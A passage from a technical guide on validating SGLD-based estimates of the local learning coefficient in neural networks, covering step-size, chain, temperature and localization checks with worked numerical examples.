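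A small deep linear network would then test the constrained draws. With two layers of width 10 and a target of rank 2, the network has 200 parameters and λ = 42 at a special optimum. A run with 100 live points that covers a factor of 100 in excess loss takes about 19,000 replacements and estimates λ with a standard error of 0.3. If the method is accurate on the polynomials but not on this network, imperfect constrained draws are the likely cause.

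## Checking an estimate when the true value is unknown

Researchers can test an estimator on polynomials and deep linear networks, where λ is known, but nobody knows λ for the language models they want to study. For those models, they can only look for errors, one kind at a time. It makes sense to start with mistakes in the code and settings, because these would make every later comparison unreliable. Any of the checks below can expose a bad estimate, but passing all of them does not prove that an estimate is correct.

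### Run the sampler on a loss with a known λ

Before estimating the LLC of the real network, it helps to run the same code and settings on a loss with a similar number of parameters and a known λ. A quadratic loss will reveal a wrong temperature, and a deep linear network adds degenerate directions to the test. If the estimate is wrong, the code or the settings are at fault, and an estimate for the real network would be unreliable.

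The test network should match the size of the network being studied because settings that work for small networks can fail for large ones. Lau and colleagues used a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for deep linear networks with about 1,000 parameters. For those with 100 million parameters, they used 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps.

The test should also include label noise, which Lau and colleagues left out. A language model can never predict text perfectly, so its mini-batch gradients stay noisy even at a minimum. This noise raises the sampling temperature, and a test without label noise would not show that effect.

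Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in deep linear networks always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. In other models λ can be lower. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, but λ = 1/4. Deep linear networks can't show whether a sampler handles these cases. The earlier loss with 500 squared and 500 fourth-power parameters, where λ = 375, would test this.

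### Halve the step size

The next check is to halve the step size and double the number of steps. For a quadratic loss, the errors from finite steps and from gradient noise are both roughly proportional to the step size, so halving it roughly halves them. If the estimate falls from 1,100 to 1,050, the remaining error is about 50 and the corrected value is about 1,000. A much larger fall suggests that the original chain was close to instability.

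If the estimate stays the same when the step size is halved and the number of steps is doubled, the step size is small enough, but both chains may be too short. Doubling the number of steps again at the same step size tests this. If the estimate rises, the shorter chain had not reached equilibrium. Halving the step size without adding steps would make the two problems hard to tell apart, because a shorter effective run also lowers the estimate.

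*Patterning* (2026), which runs SGLD on language models, used a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of that in earlier work, and took about three times as many draws, 300 in each of four chains.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) swept the step size and nβ for several training runs and checkpoints, looking for a plateau where the estimate did not depend on the step size. This is a good way to choose settings, but a plateau can also appear when the steep directions have reached equilibrium and the flat ones have hardly moved. The paper settled on nβ = 30, a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 4,000 steps, discarding 2,500 of them. With these settings and exact gradients, a quadratic direction with curvature 1 contributes almost the full 0.5 to the estimate, one with curvature 0.1 contributes about 0.19, and one with curvature 0.01 about 0.02.

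### Compare independent chains

Several chains show how much of the estimate is random. The usual formula for a standard error assumes independent samples, so it is far too optimistic for a Langevin chain. Suppose that λ is about 1,000 and that four chains each keep 5,000 steps. Under the Gamma law, a single sample has a standard deviation of about 32, so 20,000 independent samples would give a standard error of 0.22. If the loss at one step has a correlation of 0.99 with the loss at the next, and the correlation decays geometrically, the effective number of samples is smaller by a factor of

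(1 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 199.

The 20,000 steps are then worth about 100 independent samples, and the standard error is 3.2.

Mini-batch noise can hide this correlation. If the noise in the recorded losses has nine times the variance of the loss itself, the correlation between successive recorded values is only about 0.10. The same formula then gives a standard error of 0.8, a quarter of its true value. A safer method is to average each chain separately and divide the standard deviation of the averages by the square root of the number of chains. This standard error is itself uncertain by about 40% with four chains and about 27% with eight, the number used in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*.

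If the chains disagree by much more than their individual standard errors, they are probably exploring different regions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends plotting the running estimate for each chain and identifies three common failures. The estimate diverges if the gradient term is too large, keeps changing if the step size is too small, and falls if weak localization lets the chain escape to a better optimum. Plotting the loss as well helps because a running average reacts slowly. If the loss approaches equilibrium exponentially, it has reached 99% of its final value after five relaxation times, but the running average has reached only 80%.

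Agreement between chains is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chains usually all start at w* and the loss rises at the same rate in each. For example, Lau and colleagues ran four chains of 400 steps on a 1.9-million-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits, and used the repeats to judge stability. The estimates were around 1,000 and varied little between training runs. But with their step size of 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100, a quadratic direction with curvature 0.01 would contribute only about 0.08 by the last step.

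Starting some chains at a higher loss makes the comparison more informative. Their starting points can come from the end of a chain run at half the inverse temperature, where the excess loss is about twice as high under the power law. These chains should descend to the same loss that the others climb to, and if the two groups don't reach the same loss, the runs are too short.

### Change the temperature

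Under the power law, the estimate is the same at every temperature, so it should barely change when β is halved or doubled. This check matters because many studies do not use the theoretical value, β = 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that other values have proved more convenient because SGLD behaves better at them.

Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average amount by which the samples' loss exceeds the trained network's. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 60 means an excess of 2 nats per token. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.5 nats, so samples with an excess of 2 nats are much worse models than the trained one.

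An estimate that rises with β often means the localizing term is holding the samples too close to w*. A fixed step size can also make the estimate rise, because gradient noise then raises the chain's effective temperature more at higher β. An estimate that falls as β rises suggests L_n(w*) is above the minimum the chain has found.

Keeping γ fixed when changing β is important. If both change by the same factor, the localizing term restricts a quadratic direction equally at every temperature, so the estimate stays constant even if it is much too low.

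### Compare estimators that respond differently to the localizing term

A single quadratic direction shows why a second estimator helps. Let its excess loss be K = hw²/2, with w measured from w*. The sampled density is proportional to

exp(−(nβh + γ)w²/2),

so w has mean zero and variance 1/(nβh + γ). Define

s = nβh/(nβh + γ),

the share of the total restoring force that comes from the loss. The quantity nβK equals (s/2)·z², where z is a standard normal variable. Since z² has mean 1 and variance 2, the mean-loss estimator gives s/2 and the variance estimator gives s²/2.

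The slope estimator also gives s²/2, which is the derivative of the mean of nK with respect to x = 1/β. That mean is s/(2β), or nhx/(2(nh + γx)). With two separate temperatures, the estimator gives s₁s₂/2, where s₁ and s₂ are the values of s at those temperatures.

| nβh/γ | s | Mean-loss estimate | Slope or variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
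| 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The true contribution is 0.50 in every row. At s = 0.8, the mean-loss estimate is 0.40 and the variance estimate is 0.32, and dividing the second by the first gives s. The ratio of the two estimates therefore shows how much the localizing term lowers the result. If s is the same in every direction, squaring the mean-loss estimate and dividing by the variance estimate gives the correct λ.

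For the digit-classifying networks that Cai measured, this gives s ≈ 0.71 at epoch 40 and 0.61 at epoch 100. The corrected LLCs would be about 360 and 610, compared with mean-loss estimates of 253 and 373. These corrections assume that the localizing term explains the whole gap, although short chains could also contribute.

A small gap between the two estimates can be misleading when s varies between directions. Suppose that 1,000 directions have s close to 1 and another 1,000 have s = 0.1. The true λ is 1,000, but the mean-loss estimate is 550 and the variance estimate is 505. They differ by only 8% because the weakly curved directions contribute little to either. Reducing γ to a tenth of its value would raise the mean-loss estimate to about 760 and reveal the problem, provided the chain stayed in the same neighbourhood.

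Published settings differ greatly in how much curvature a direction needs to reach s = 0.8. The table uses those of Hitchcock and Hoogland for deep linear networks, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* for regression transformers, and *Patterning* for the other two:

| Networks | nβ | γ | Curvature needed for s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | 72,400 | 1 | 0.00006 |
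| Regression transformers | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0013 |
| Models that check whether brackets balance | 100 | 500 | 20 |
| Language models | 30 | 300 | 40 |

With the language-model settings, a direction with curvature 1 would contribute 0.045 to a mean-loss estimate instead of 0.5. When s is this small, the contribution is nearly proportional to the curvature, so the estimate mostly measures curvature. With the regression settings, the localizing term has little effect, but the chain length limits what the estimate includes.

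### What agreement cannot reveal

If two samplers explore the same part of a degenerate set, all the estimators can give the same wrong value. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC at the origin is 1/4. Suppose both samplers start there but spend most of the run far out along the line w₁ = 0, where λ is 1/2. The mean-loss, slope and variance estimators then all return about 1/2. A different sampler helps only if it can reach regions the first one missed.

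Two samplers will also agree on a wrong mean-loss estimate if w* is not a minimum, because both subtract the same L_n(w*). This is how negative estimates arise. Cai works out the simplest case, a loss with gradient g and no curvature. The localizing term and the slope balance at a point below w*, and the two estimators give

mean-loss: −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, variance: +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a gradient of length 1, the two values are −3 and 3. With nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, even a gradient of length 0.001 gives about −5,200 and 5,200. None of these values, including the positive ones, gives any information about λ.

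In a curved basin where the localizing term is negligible, the mean-loss estimate is too low by nβδ, where δ is the difference between L_n(w*) and the minimum. If λ = 1,000 and nβ = 72,400, the estimate becomes negative once δ exceeds 0.014. At δ = 0.007 it is about 490, which looks plausible, so a positive estimate does not show that w* is a minimum. When L_n(w*) is above the minimum, the variance and slope estimates exceed the mean-loss estimate, whereas the localizing term makes them fall below it. These two effects can cancel, making the estimates agree. For example, at s = 0.8, raising nβL_n(w*) by 0.08 makes all the estimates equal 0.32.

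A fully trained network may still not be at a minimum of the loss used for sampling. Weight decay stops training at a point where the gradient of the loss balances the pull towards smaller weights. When Lau and colleagues trained with weight decay, they left the penalty out of the loss used for sampling. For their language model, they sampled using the validation loss, which has its minimum at a slightly different place from the training loss.

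The estimate may not be positive even when w* is a local minimum of the sampled loss, because a Gaussian penalty cannot guarantee that the chain stays where w* has the lowest loss. Lau and colleagues note that a chain can move from a local minimum to a region of lower loss. Barajas-Solano states that the estimate is strictly positive when w* is a local minimum, which would be true if the chain never reached such a region.

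They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, but warn that these can keep the sampler from exploring properly. All three can make a negative estimate positive without making it correct. To measure a minimum, it is better to keep training on the exact loss the sampler will use until the gradient nearly vanishes. For an early checkpoint, however, this would replace the network under study with a different one.

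### When the order of the estimates is enough

An estimate needs to be accurate in absolute terms if it will be compared with a theoretical λ or used to calculate a free energy. A biased estimate is usually enough for following one model through training, provided that the bias is about the same at every checkpoint.

The settings therefore have to stay the same throughout. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varied only the sampler on one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimated LLC at every step size tested. One possible explanation, based on the formula for s, is that curvatures are spread evenly over many powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in γ suppresses about the same number of additional directions.

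However, the bias can vary even when the sampler settings are fixed. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. For each set of experiments, they chose sampler settings in one calibration run and reused them. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. But in a chain with their step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, a quadratic direction with curvature 1 contributes about 0.46 to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes about 0.12. If a higher learning rate leads to a flatter minimum, the estimate can fall even though λ stays the same. Repeating the two extreme cases with chains ten times as long would test this explanation.

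Lau and colleagues also removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, which they report were too rare to change the curves. When such failures are common, removing only the negative values would raise the average, so a study should state how many estimates it removed at each checkpoint.

One can check a trend by repeating the whole curve with other settings and seeing whether it still rises and falls in the same way. Choosing the settings on several checkpoints, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, is safer than tuning on the final model alone. Cai repeated the measurements at four localization strengths γ for five networks. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the corrected variance fell early in training and rose later. The pattern is therefore robust to γ, but the early fall may not be a fall in λ, because a steep slope also produces a large variance.

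A measurement that uses no sampler provides a more independent check. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates with how far they could compress Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. With quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a code that first describes the model and then the data has an excess length of λ log n to leading order.

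The correlation with compressibility supports using LLC estimates to rank checkpoints, but it does not confirm their absolute values. Curvature could also explain part of the correlation. If the loss is quadratic, rounding weights to a grid of spacing q raises the loss by about q²/24 times the sum of the curvatures, so a sharper minimum needs more bits to keep the increase equally small. A strongly localized LLC estimate also rises with that sum. Comparing checkpoints with similar total curvature would show whether the LLC estimate predicts compressibility beyond what curvature explains.
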